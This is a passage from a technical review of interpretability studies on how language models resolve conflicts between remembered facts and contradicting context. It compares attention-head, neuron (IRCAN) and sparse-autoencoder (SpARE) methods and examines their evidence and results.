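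To measure single heads, Ortu and colleagues used the same difference of logits as Yu and colleagues, with the sign reversed. Two of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for about 70% of all the contributions in favour of the memory answer. Both put most of their attention weight on "Google", not on "iPhone" as one would expect. They lowered the logit of "Google" more than any other head in the model did, and didn't particularly raise that of "Apple".

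The interventions are consistent with this account. Removing both heads cut the share of memory answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying each head's attention weight on the false answer by five raised that share from 4% to 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

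Some of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of GPT-2 small's vocabulary, the head's attention to a token makes that token one of the ten whose logits fall most. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text.

The head can do all this without containing a fact about Apple. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are also the two heads that lower the correct name in Wang and colleagues' Mary and John task, because the correct answer there is a copied word and these heads suppress copying. On a conflict prompt, suppressing the copied word helps the memory answer, so the same head looks like a memory head.

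### How to tell retrieval from suppression

A score based on the difference between two answers' logits can't distinguish retrieval from suppression. In an invented example, "Rome" has a logit of 6, "Madrid" 5 and "Paris" 4. A retrieval head adds 3 to "Paris", so "Paris" becomes the answer with 7. A suppression head instead subtracts 3 from "Rome", so "Madrid" becomes the answer with 5. Both heads get the same score because each moves "Paris" from 2 behind "Rome" to 1 ahead of it, but only the retrieval head makes the model give the memory answer, "Paris".

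Several kinds of evidence can distinguish retrieval heads from suppression heads. The simplest test is to report the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" separately, as Ortu and colleagues did. The head's attention weights also help, because a retrieval head should attend to "France" and a suppression head to "Rome". Another test is to delete the false sentence. A retrieval head should still raise the logit for "Paris", while a suppression head has no copied "Rome" left to lower. Finally, an intervention that works by suppression should produce more answers that match neither the model's memory nor the context, at least where that memory is weak.

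Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated Ortu and colleagues' experiments and confirmed the suppression finding in both models. However, only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small passed the filter that the original study described, so the model may not have memorised the facts in many of the others. They therefore refiltered the data.

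They then replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?". GPT-2 small gave 2,158 memory answers and 2,171 context answers. After they strengthened heads 10.7 and 11.10, context answers fell to 175, but memory answers rose only to 2,751. The remaining 1,403 answers matched neither. Most of the lost context answers therefore did not become memory answers. This is what we would expect if the heads only block copying.

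The same study also gives reason to doubt that some of the memory answers came from memory. When the researchers sorted the original prompts by subject, the intervention produced a majority of memory answers only for cars, computers and telecoms. Names of cars and computers often begin with the maker's name, as in "Honda Aviator", so a model that has stopped copying the false answer can get "Honda" from the prompt without recalling anything.

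In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the context answer. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the memory answer, raised the share of memory answers from 15% to at most 22%. The results don't show whether the choice between answers depends on more heads in this model or the logit lens fails to find the right ones.

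### Sorting heads by relevance

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, used a different score on three instruction-tuned models, including the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. (The others were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it.) They start from the logit of the model's answer and pass it backwards through the network, giving each component a share of the credit, its relevance. They keep only positive relevance, which goes to components that helped to raise the logit. A head's score is

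$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{document}}\big[R_h(y_c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{no document}}\big[R_h(y_m)\big]$$

where $R_h$ is the head's relevance, $y_c$ is the context answer from an altered NQ-Swap document, and $y_m$ is the correct answer that the model gives without any document. The 100 heads with the highest scores are "in-context" heads and the 100 with the lowest are "parametric" heads, which correspond roughly to context heads and memory heads.

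The correspondence is only rough because the score doesn't measure what a head does to the memory answer during a conflict. The memory half of the score comes from prompts with no document, where there is no false answer to suppress, and the score also discards negative relevance. A head like 10.7 is therefore unlikely to appear on the memory list. A head equally relevant in both conditions scores zero and appears on neither list, however important it is. Kahardipraja and colleagues acknowledge that several heads have inhibitory effects and that some serve both roles.

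Their heads clearly affect the answers. In Llama, removing 20 heads of the kind each setting should depend on lowered recall by 13.9% to 63.8%, depending on the test, while removing random heads had hardly any effect. When memory and context conflicted on NQ-Swap, removing context heads made the model give the memory answer much more often, and removing memory heads made it give the context answer slightly more often.

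Removing context heads also lowered recall when the model had no document to read, which didn't fit the simple division. Kahardipraja and colleagues explain this by splitting context heads into task heads, which draw mainly on the question and help the model work out what is being asked, and retrieval heads, which copy the answer from the document rather than retrieving it from memory. The model needs its task heads whichever source it uses, so removing context heads can also damage its understanding of questions.

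The researchers tested each group separately by moving head outputs from one prompt to another, using biographies of 4,255 people. A head output reused this way is called a function vector.

- For task heads, they recorded outputs on a question, such as one about a birthplace, and inserted them into another person's biography with no question attached. Llama answered the missing question with a recall of 94.8%, against 18.0% for random heads.
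- For memory heads, they recorded outputs on an unfinished statement about one person and inserted them into a question about someone else. Llama gave the first person's details with a recall of 38.8%, against 6.7% for random heads.
- For retrieval heads, they hid the title of a famous poem in a biography and increased the heads' attention weights on it. Llama copied the title with a recall of 93.5%, against 15.9% for random heads.

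The memory-head result is the best evidence in these studies that some heads carry remembered information, because suppressing a copied word can't easily make the model name an unrelated person's birthplace when the prompt doesn't mention it. But most of the transfers failed, and the heads might instead carry the person's identity, which later layers use to look up the birthplace. Kahardipraja and colleagues expected these heads to contain information about the person that may or may not include the answer.

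### Different heads, less recitation

Even if removing a group of heads weakens a model's memory, the memory may not reside in those heads. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) give a reason for this caution in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*. They studied recitation, in which a model is given the first $k$ tokens of a passage from its training data and reproduces the next $k$ exactly. Their prompts contain no false statement, so the study isn't about knowledge conflicts.

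They trained an on/off switch for each head, keeping the model's weights fixed, to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting text. They didn't look for memory heads either. They trained the switches once on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and once on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

The two searches picked different sets of heads, and removing either set greatly reduced recitation. In GPT-2 XL, the WikiText search removed 729 of the 1,200 heads and the LAMBADA search removed 558. With $k = 32$, the number of recited passages fell from 5,540 to 473 after the WikiText search and to 1,133 after the LAMBADA search. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is spread widely across the attention heads.

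To judge how different the two sets are, we need to know how many heads they share. They contain 729 and 558 of the model's 1,200 heads, so they must share at least 87. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 339 on average. A much larger overlap would suggest a common core of heads that both searches found.

The random controls raise a bigger problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 374 heads chosen with WikiText cut recited passages from 20,000 to 3,500, and removing 374 random heads cut them to 4,751. For the 244 heads chosen with LAMBADA, the figures were 7,222 and 7,503. The choice of heads therefore had a fairly small effect on recitation. It had a large effect on general ability: perplexity on WikiText, which is lower when a model predicts text better, improved from 6.90 to 6.73 with the chosen heads and worsened to 17.20 with random ones. (Pythia is the safer comparison because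 the random counts for GPT-2 XL are identical for two different numbers of removed heads, which may be an error.)

Exact recitation is also fragile. If pruning left a model with a 95% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would complete all 32 tokens only 19% of the time. Pruning can therefore greatly reduce the number of recited passages by causing small errors almost anywhere, without removing any stored text.

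In conflicts between memory and context, a list of heads shows what an answer depended on under a particular intervention. It doesn't show that those heads store the fact, or that only this list would have had that effect. The comparison with PH3 is limited because PH3 usually removes about 5% of heads, while this study removed between 24% and 61%, and a much smaller intervention could still be more specific.

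### Do the lists overlap?

The methods differ in what they measure and in what they do to the heads afterwards.

| Study | Criterion for choosing heads | Prompts | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues (PH3) | Patching the head changes one answer's lead over the other | Capitals | Set a small share of heads to zero |
| Yu and colleagues | The head's output favours one answer's logit over the other's | Capitals | Scale one head |
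| Ortu and colleagues | The same difference of logits | CounterFact | Multiply two or three attention weights by five |
| Kahardipraja and colleagues | Relevance with a document minus relevance without one | NQ-Swap | Remove up to 100 heads, move outputs, raise attention weights |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | The model predicts text as well without the head | WikiText or LAMBADA | Set 24% to 61% of heads to zero |

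None of these papers appears to report how many of its heads are also on another paper's list for the same model. Ortu and colleagues compare their results with those of Yu and colleagues only in words. They note that the earlier study found more heads favouring the memorized fact, including some in early layers, and suggest that differences in topic range, prompt wording or type of intervention could explain this. Kahardipraja and colleagues compare their context heads with heads that another method picked by attention weight, but they measure the effect of removing the heads rather than the overlap between the two lists. Removing 20 of their heads lowered recall about as much as removing 100 of the others.

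Methods agree most clearly on heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small, which studies of names, ordinary text and false facts all found. But the evidence for suppression is also strongest for these heads, so we learn little from the agreement about where a model retrieves facts.

Comparing the methods directly would take little work. PH3 and Yu and colleagues' method have both been run on GPT-2 XL with capital cities, and PH3 and Ortu and colleagues' work both cover Pythia-6.9B. One check could be whether Yu and colleagues' memory head, 35.19, is among the heads that PH3 prunes to favour context. At its usual setting PH3 prunes 60 heads in GPT-2 XL, so a head picked at random has a one in twenty chance of being among them. Checking Yu and colleagues' context head would require a new search, because their paper numbers it 25.20 in one place and 29.20 in others.

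A small overlap wouldn't prove that either list is wrong, because the methods may favour heads with different mechanisms. PH3's memory score is computed by corrupting only "France", so it should favour heads that retrieve the answer from memory. A logit difference gives equal credit to heads that suppress "Rome". A useful comparison would first sort the heads on each list by mechanism and then count the matches.

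## How does IRCAN find neurons that respond to context?

IRCAN, short for "Identifying and Reweighting Context-Aware Neurons", searches the feed-forward layers instead of the attention heads, and it strengthens the components it selects where PH3 removes them. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IRCAN*, give the example of LLaMA-2-7B, which they told that India had overtaken China as the most populous country. Asked which country has the most people, the model still answered "China". (The lead author is a different Shi from the one who proposed context-aware decoding.)

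Earlier research reported "knowledge neurons", feed-forward neurons that store and express facts. Shi and colleagues guessed that feed-forward layers also contain neurons that specialize in processing context. At the last token, such a neuron can respond to the sentence about India only after attention has carried information from that sentence to the last token.

### Scoring a neuron

To score one neuron on one prompt, IRCAN goes through three steps:

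1. Run the model on the question alone and record the neuron's activation, $v_q$.
2. Run the model on the context and the question together and record the new activation, $v_{c,q}$.
3. Keep the context in the prompt, move the neuron's activation gradually from $v_q$ to $v_{c,q}$, and add up the effect on the probability of the correct answer.

The "correct" answer here is whichever answer the context supports, even if it is false. The technique in the third step is called integrated gradients, and it gives the neuron the score

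$$\mathrm{Attr} = (v_{c,q} - v_q)\int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P}{\partial v}\Big(v_q + \alpha\,(v_{c,q} - v_q)\Big)\,d\alpha$$

where $P$ is the probability of the correct answer, $v$ is the neuron's activation, and $\alpha$ marks how far the activation has moved. In practice, a sum over 20 evenly spaced points replaces the integral:

$$\mathrm{Attr} \approx \frac{v_{c,q} - v_q}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P}{\partial v}\Big(v_q + \tfrac{k}{20}\,(v_{c,q} - v_q)\Big)$$

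Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 1 for the question alone and 3 once the sentence about India is in the prompt. Suppose also that the probability of "India" is $P = 0.1 + 0.05v^2$, where $v$ is the activation, so the slope is $0.1v$. The 20 points are 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 3.0, and their slopes add up to 4.1. The score is therefore $(2/20) \times 4.1 = 0.41$.

The exact integral is 0.40, which equals the probability of "India" at an activation of 3 (0.55) minus its probability at an activation of 1 (0.15). The two match because adding up a curve's slope between two points gives the difference in height. When only one neuron's activation changes, its score is therefore the effect of replacing its question-only value by its value with context. This makes IRCAN's score similar to PH3's path patching, except that IRCAN lets activations in later layers change in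 response.

Integrating also avoids a weakness of the simple gradient score that Jin and colleagues abandoned. In the example, the slope at an activation of 3 is 0.3, so using that gradient alone would give an estimate of $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, which is 50% more than the true effect. If the curve were flat there, the estimate would be zero.

LLaMA-2-13B has more than half a million feed-forward neurons, so computing their scores one at a time would be far too slow. Shi and colleagues searched this model on a whole dataset in less than 18 hours on one GPU, so they must have moved many neurons together, which lets one backward pass supply all their slopes. If so, a neuron's score is its share of a joint change and may differ from the effect it would have alone.

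Unlike PH3's score, IRCAN's tracks only the context answer, not the memory answer. A neuron could therefore score well by making every country name more likely, or by responding to any sentence before the question. Scoring the neurons again with an irrelevant sentence as the context would show how many respond to what the context contains.

### From scores to a few neurons

IRCAN first discards neurons whose scores fall below a threshold, set at 10%. It then lists the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each example and labels the neurons that appear on the most lists "context-aware". This count favours neurons that recur across prompts over neurons that have a huge effect on only a few.

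IRCAN then multiplies the weights of each selected neuron $n$ by a factor $\beta$:

$$\hat{W}(n) = \beta\,W(n)$$

Multiplying the neuron's row of $W_2$ by $\beta$, for example, makes the neuron add $\beta$ times its usual vector to the residual stream. Shi and colleagues tried between 1 and 16 neurons and values of $\beta$ from 2 to 20, and chose the best combination for each model and dataset. In LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy rose and then fell as they increased either the number of neurons or $\beta$. They illustrate the effect of $\beta$ with 14 neurons, about 0.004% of the neurons in that model.

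IRCAN strengthens the weights once, before anyone uses the model, so unlike CAD it adds no computation when the model answers. But the stronger weights stay in place for every prompt, including prompts with no conflict. IRCAN also steers the model only towards context.

### Results on sayings and multiple-choice questions

Shi and colleagues used MemoTrap, the test of familiar sayings with unusual endings, and two multiple-choice datasets, COSE_KRE and ECARE_KRE. For each question in the latter two, the creators picked a wrong option, had ChatGPT write an explanation supporting it, and counted that option as correct. One question is where you would find magazines alongside many other printed works. The context is that doctors' offices often provide magazines for waiting patients, so the target answer is "doctor" rather than "bookstore".

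The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the context.

| Dataset | Model | Unchanged | CAD | IRCAN | IRCAN and CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap | Gemma-2B | 23.24 | 24.52 | 24.73 | 27.08 |
| | LLaMA-2-7B | 24.52 | 44.56 | 56.08 | 61.83 |
| | Amber (7B) | 24.95 | 36.07 | 41.15 | 45.84 |
| | LLaMA-3-8B | 20.26 | 39.66 | 47.76 | 54.37 |
| | LLaMA-2-13B | 27.08 | 39.23 | 52.24 | 58.64 |
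| COSE_KRE | Gemma-2B-it | 35.02 | 37.97 | 39.12 | 41.90 |
| | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 36.66 | 41.57 | 45.01 | 48.61 |
| | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 39.93 | 52.86 | 42.72 | 51.55 |
| | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 49.75 | 56.96 | 49.26 | 57.77 |
| ECARE_KRE | Gemma-2B-it | 75.49 | 77.76 | 77.38 | 82.38 |
| | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 55.04 | 73.70 | 76.06 | 80.96 |
| | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 57.40 | 69.56 | 57.87 | 69.37 |
| | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 68.90 | 78.13 | 69.84 | 78.42 |

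On MemoTrap, IRCAN more than doubled the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B and clearly beat CAD on four of the five models. On the fifth, Gemma-2B, accuracy rose only from 23.24% to 24.73%. The percentages fit a test set of 469 prompts, so IRCAN's lead over CAD on Gemma-2B appears to be one correct answer.

For most models, Shi and colleagues also report the share of familiar endings (the memory answers), so we can work out how often an ending matched neither memory nor context. In LLaMA-2-7B, IRCAN cut familiar endings from 50.96% to 18.55%, while endings that matched neither stayed at about 25%. Almost all of the lost memory answers therefore became context answers. In Gemma-2B, by contrast, IRCAN and CAD together cut familiar endings from 35.82% to 17.27%, and endings that matched neither rose from about 41% to 56%. Most of the lost memory answers therefore became endings that didn't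 follow the instruction either.

The multiple-choice results are much more mixed. IRCAN did better than CAD in only three of the eight comparisons. It added less than three points to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's score on COSE_KRE and less than half a point on ECARE_KRE, while CAD added about 12 or 13 points on each. LLaMA-2-13B-Chat did slightly worse on COSE_KRE with IRCAN than without it. Rewording the question to ask for an opinion takes the least compute of the methods, and it gave LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct its highest scores in the table, 60.23% and 73.80%. But it made LLaMA-2-13B-Chat do worse, so it isn't a general solution.

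Shi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's explanations may contain inaccurate information, which would make it hard to find the right neurons. But this doesn't account for why IRCAN helped Gemma-2B-it and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat using the same explanations. They also note that these questions require the model to reason from the context, whereas the MemoTrap prompt states the required word, and this may be closer to the real reason. Strengthening a few neurons that promote a word already in the prompt could solve MemoTrap but do little for a question whose context only hints at the answer.

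Even the large gain for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on ECARE_KRE is hard to interpret. Each question has only two options, so guessing would score about 50%, and the unchanged model scored 55.04%. It scored exactly the same with the opinion prompt, as it would if it picked the same letter every time. Some of the 21-point gain may come from the model no longer doing this.

IRCAN is most dependable when added to CAD. The combination beat IRCAN alone in all 13 comparisons and CAD alone in 11, and both exceptions were with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. On MemoTrap, adding IRCAN raised CAD's score by 3 to 19 points. On the multiple-choice questions, the gain over CAD was 4 to 7 points for the two smaller models and under one point for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. CAD adjusts only the final logits, so the two methods act at different places.

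None of the three datasets tests a case like the one about India, in which the context updates a fact the model has learned. MemoTrap is about strings of words and the other two are about common sense. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they used only a few synthetic datasets and leave retrieved documents and long contexts for later work.

### Were the right neurons chosen?

As a control, Shi and colleagues strengthened the same number of randomly chosen neurons and averaged the results over ten runs. Accuracy stayed close to that of the unchanged model, so IRCAN's effect depends on which neurons it strengthens. Jin and colleagues did not include a control with random components in PH3's main results.

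A stricter control would use random neurons from the same layers as IRCAN's, with similar activations. IRCAN's neurons are mostly in the top layers, close to the output, and its scoring favours neurons whose activations change a lot. Most neurons picked at random from the whole model will be in lower layers or barely active, and multiplying a value near zero by seven changes little. Comparing IRCAN's neurons with more similar ones would show whether sensitivity to context matters, or whether strengthening any active neuron near the output has much the same effect.

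The researchers also set the selected neurons' weights to zero. They report that accuracy fell substantially compared with IRCAN, but IRCAN boosts these neurons, so the drop combines the effect of losing the boost with the effect of losing the neurons. If the model normally relies on these neurons to follow context, accuracy should also fall below that of the unchanged model. This second comparison corresponds to PH3's knockouts.

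For IRCAN, Shi and colleagues selected neurons separately for each dataset and tested them on the same dataset. They split each dataset at random into two halves, used one to choose the number of neurons and the strength, and reported accuracy on the other. They don't specify which half supplied the examples for scoring the neurons. If they came partly or wholly from the test half, the scoring used test answers, though choosing at most 16 neurons leaves little room to memorize hundreds of answers. Either way, the results show only that the neurons work on new prompts of the same kind.

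In an appendix, the researchers tested whether IRCAN selects similar neurons when the prompt is reworded. They searched Gemma-2B-it and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on COSE_KRE with two prompts each and compared the top 300 neurons. More than half were the same, where chance would produce almost no overlap. But the two prompts differed only in their last few words, such as whether "The correct answer is" or "Answer:" came before the reply. IRCAN also strengthens at most 16 neurons, so the overlap among the top 16 would be more informative.

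### What happened to general ability

Shi and colleagues ran nine models on six standard benchmarks before and after IRCAN, a check that is missing for PH3. They conclude that the method rarely affects general ability. Average scores for six models support this, changing by about half a point or less, but those for LLaMA-2-13B, LLaMA-3-8B and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct fell by between 1.5 and 2.8 points.

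These averages include some large losses. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, LLaMA-2-13B fell from 23.12% to 12.36% and LLaMA-3-8B from 50.72% to 36.92%. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct lost eight points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. GSM8K is the only one of the six benchmarks that requires a written solution, so small errors can add up, as they do in exact recitation. A user who needs the model to reason at length could lose a lot of accuracy in exchange for better use of context.

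LLaMA-2-7B gained the most on MemoTrap but lost less than one point on GSM8K, so larger gains don't always come with larger losses. Shi and colleagues chose the number of neurons and the strength based only on accuracy on conflicts. A search that also penalized losses on maths might find settings that do less damage to the other models.

### Is the conflict in the heads or in the feed-forward layers?

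Most of the neurons IRCAN finds are in the top layers. This seems to contradict PH3's experiments, in which Jin and colleagues silenced the late feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL and the answer hardly changed. Two other studies also describe feed-forward layers as important, but as a source of memory.

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied cases in which a retrieved document is correct and relevant, and the model still contradicts it or adds unsupported claims. They used Llama2-7B-chat and RAGTruth, a collection of responses that people had checked for such errors. To estimate how much memory each feed-forward layer adds, they applied the logit lens just before the layer and just after it, and compared the two predictions:

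$$\mathcal{P}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q(x^{\mathrm{mid},\ell})\,\|\,q(x^{\ell})\big)$$

Here $x^{\mathrm{mid},\ell}$ and $x^{\ell}$ are the residual stream before and after the feed-forward layer, and $q$ turns each into probabilities over the vocabulary. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

In the late layers, this score was higher for responses with errors than for truthful ones. Sun and colleagues call the late layers with the strongest correlation "Knowledge FFNs" and conclude that these layers add too much memory to the residual stream. They also found that, for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the part of the context that the head attended to was closer in meaning to the response when the response was truthful. Further analysis suggested that the heads usually attended to the right text and that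 the model lost the information later.

They then amplified the output of the Knowledge FFNs and, separately, added noise to the attention scores of heads that copy text. Both changes affected the model's loss on truthful responses significantly more than the same changes to other layers or heads did.

The score can't show that the added information came from memory. Suppose attention has already brought "India" to the last token, and a late feed-forward layer then raises the probability of "India" from 0.5 to 0.9. The layer gets a high "parametric knowledge" score because it changes the prediction a lot, even though it strengthens the context answer. IRCAN would classify the neurons behind this change as context-aware. The correlation with errors makes memory a plausible source in the RAGTruth responses, but the two studies could have opposite names for the same behaviour.

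*ParamMute* (2025) describes a method that suppresses selected feed-forward layers to make models more faithful to retrieved documents. Suppressing the bottom feed-forward layers instead greatly reduced the model's use of the context. Suppressing middle or random layers worked better than suppressing the bottom ones, but not as well as suppressing the selected ones. However, suppression is only one part of the system, and removing it increased the measure of memory answers by only about 0.8%. These results are modest evidence that the selected layers are a major source of memory answers.

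These findings are easier to reconcile with PH3's when we compare what each experiment changed. Jin and colleagues silenced whole blocks, and each feed-forward block in GPT-2 XL contains 6,400 neurons. Suppose some neurons in a late block add 3 to the logit of "Rome" and others add 3 to the logit of "Paris". Silencing the block removes both contributions and leaves the gap between the two logits unchanged. Multiplying only the "Rome" neurons by seven raises their contribution from 3 to 21 and changes the gap by 18.

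A large $\beta$ on even a single neuron can change the answer much more than a knockout can, as can a negative weight on a head. IRCAN's main results and the feed-forward test by Sun and colleagues both use amplification, so neither directly conflicts with the finding that a knockout had little effect. This reasoning doesn't apply to *ParamMute*, which suppresses layers as PH3 does.

The tasks differ too. In the France prompt, the model has to retrieve one fact about a named subject, and PH3's knockouts did show that early feed-forward layers matter for that. In MemoTrap, the first words of a saying cue a fixed ending. A RAGTruth response may be many sentences long, and Sun and colleagues average their score over those sentences. Late feed-forward layers might contribute more to stock phrases and long answers than to the name of a capital. PH3's block knockouts also used different models,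 GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, whose feed-forward layers have a simpler design than those in LLaMA and Gemma.

Finally, the experiments measured different outcomes. Jin and colleagues recorded the probability of the answer the model first gave. Sun and colleagues' score reflects any shift in the prediction, including one that only makes the leading answer more likely. A layer can therefore score highly without affecting which answer is most likely.

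Heads and neurons may be successive steps of one process, in which a head copies "Rome" to the last token and late neurons then strengthen it. Researchers could test this in LLaMA-2-7B, on which both PH3 and IRCAN have been run, by silencing PH3's context heads and measuring IRCAN's neurons again. If the neurons returned to their question-only values, they would depend on those heads, whereas unchanged values would mean that the context reaches them through other heads.

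## How does SpARE find features linked to the choice between memory and context?

SpARE edits the residual stream, which the heads and neurons write to, rather than the heads and neurons themselves. Zhao and colleagues chose this approach because a single number inside a language model usually helps to represent many unrelated things, so changing it to favour memory can also disturb grammar, arithmetic or anything else that depends on it. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to get units that each represent one thing.

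### Splitting the residual stream into features

An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. The encoder produces the list:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_\theta(h - b) + b_\theta\big)$$

The decoder rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{h} = g(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i f_i + b$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one token and one layer, and $\sigma$ is a function whose output is never negative. Each $z_i$ is the activation of one feature, and $f_i$ is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt vector. In Llama3-8B, $h$ has 4,096 entries and $z$ has 131,072.

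The SAE learns to rebuild $h$ accurately while using only a few features at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will then respond to one recognizable property of the text. SpARE selects features only by how their activations relate to the model's answers, so it works without identifying those properties. Zhao and colleagues assume that a small group of features might together control the choice between memory and context, but that no single feature does.

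### Detecting a conflict and predicting the answer

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) first trained the classifiers that detect a conflict in the middle layers in a preliminary study, *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. They trained one for each layer of Llama3-8B on the vectors at the last token, using NQ-Swap questions with either an altered document or one that agreed with the model's memory.

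In the early layers, the classifier did no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose above chance at around layer 8 and peaked at around layer 14, where it reached about 90% on questions that weren't in its training data.

Swapping an answer can leave a document slightly odd, so some of this accuracy may come from the classifier detecting the alteration rather than the conflict. A useful control would be to alter documents about facts the model never learned, since these wouldn't contradict its memory. Llama2-7B showed the same pattern on NQ-Swap and two other datasets, so the result isn't limited to one model or one collection of documents. However, the other datasets also contain false passages, so the same explanation could apply to them.

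Even a perfect conflict detector wouldn't explain the model's choice. Suppose a model sees 100 prompts like the France example, all containing a conflict, and answers 60 from the context and 40 from memory. The detector gives the same output for every prompt, whether the model answers "Rome" or "Paris". To control which source the model uses, researchers need to find what differs between the two groups, and then show that changing it changes the answer.

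In the same preliminary study, Zhao and colleagues therefore trained another classifier on conflict prompts alone to predict which of the two answers the model would give. Its performance peaked at around layer 16 in Llama3-8B, slightly later than the conflict detector's. They take this as a sign that the model detects the conflict first and then selects a source. This order is plausible, but the peaks show only where each kind of information is easiest to read. The classifier could also be picking up how familiar the question is, which would help to predict the answer even if the model didn't use it to choose a source.

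### How SpARE selects and edits features

SpARE starts from the same split by answer and turns it into an edit in four steps.

1. **Collect.** Run the model on conflict prompts and sort them into those it answered from the context ($C$) and those it answered from memory ($M$). Record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and encode it with the SAE.
2. **Rank.** For each feature, compute the mutual information between its activation $Z_i$ and the kind of answer $Y$. Keep the highest-ranked features.
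3. **Build two vectors.** Assign each of these features to the kind of answer for which its average activation is higher.
4. **Edit.** On a new prompt, remove the features linked to the unwanted answer and add those linked to the wanted one.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(Z_i;Y) = \sum_{z}\sum_{y \in \{C,M\}} P(z,y)\,\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

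The mutual information is zero if a feature's activation is unrelated to which answer the model gave. In each layer, SpARE selects the features with the highest mutual information until they account for a fixed share of the total: 7% in Llama3-8B, 6% in Llama2-7B and 1% in Gemma2-9B. In layer 24 of Gemma2-9B, this leaves 60 of 131,072 features, of which 42 are associated with context answers and 18 with memory answers. Zhao and colleagues found that the method needs about 128 collected examples to work well.

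The context vector $z_C$ holds the average activation of each context feature on prompts with context answers, and zeros everywhere else. The memory vector $z_M$ does the same for memory features. To steer towards memory, SpARE computes an amount to remove and an amount to add for each feature:

$$z_i^- = \min\{z_i,\ z_{C,i}\}$$

$$z_i^+ = \max\{z_{M,i} - z_i,\ 0\}$$

It then changes the residual stream:

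$$h' = h + \alpha\big(-g(z^-) + g(z^+)\big)$$

The decoder $g$ turns both lists back into directions in the residual stream (its constant $b$ cancels out), and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Swapping $z_C$ and $z_M$ steers the model towards context instead.

The caps adapt the edit to each prompt. For example, suppose a context feature has an average activation of 4 when the model follows the context, and an activation of 3 on the France prompt (these numbers are invented). Steering towards memory subtracts $\min\{3, 4\} = 3$, which reduces the activation to zero. Steering towards context adds $\max\{4 - 3, 0\} = 1$, which raises it to the average. If the activation were already 6, steering towards context would add nothing, and steering towards memory would subtract 4.

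However, they apply before the multiplication by $\alpha$, which Zhao and colleagues set to 2 for Llama3-8B. In the example, steering towards memory then subtracts 6 units of the feature's direction when only 3 were present. This is closer to the negative weight that Yu and colleagues put on a memory head than to a knockout, so the effect may again overstate how much the model normally relies on these directions.

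SpARE keeps the original vector and adds only the difference that changing $z$ makes to the decoder's output. When the researchers tried the simpler design of letting the decoder rebuild the whole vector from the changed $z$, accuracy fell almost to zero, because the rebuilt vector loses information that the model needs. The features therefore describe the residual stream incompletely, and something relevant to the choice between memory and context could lie in the part they miss.

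### Results on NQ-Swap and Macnoise

Zhao and colleagues tested SpARE on NQ-Swap and on Macnoise, another set of questions with documents altered to support a false answer. Each prompt contained three worked examples to show the answer format. The documents in these examples agreed with the model's memory, so they did not indicate which source to prefer.

SpARE edited layers 13 to 16 of Llama3-8B, layers 12 to 15 of Llama2-7B, and layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 of Gemma2-9B, in each case at the last token of the prompt. When the researchers edited one layer at a time, the middle layers gave the most control. The conflict detector also worked best in these layers.

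The table shows exact match with the intended answer for Llama3-8B, in per cent.

| Method | NQ-Swap, more memory | NQ-Swap, more context | Macnoise, more memory | Macnoise, more context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.63 | 42.69 | 18.96 | 69.36 |
| TaskVec | 24.16 | 41.88 | 21.23 | 88.47 |
| ActAdd | 37.87 | 51.91 | 26.17 | 73.01 |
| CAD | 33.72 | 65.65 | 28.58 | 78.69 |
| Worked examples | 43.73 | 73.35 | 29.54 | 51.75 |
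| SpARE | 47.51 | 77.69 | 30.72 | 92.24 |

TaskVec replaces the residual stream at one layer with an average taken from prompts that led to the desired kind of answer. ActAdd adds that average and subtracts the average for the other kind. "Worked examples" means that the three examples in the prompt contain a false document, followed by the kind of answer the user wants. Three other baselines did worse than SpARE throughout.

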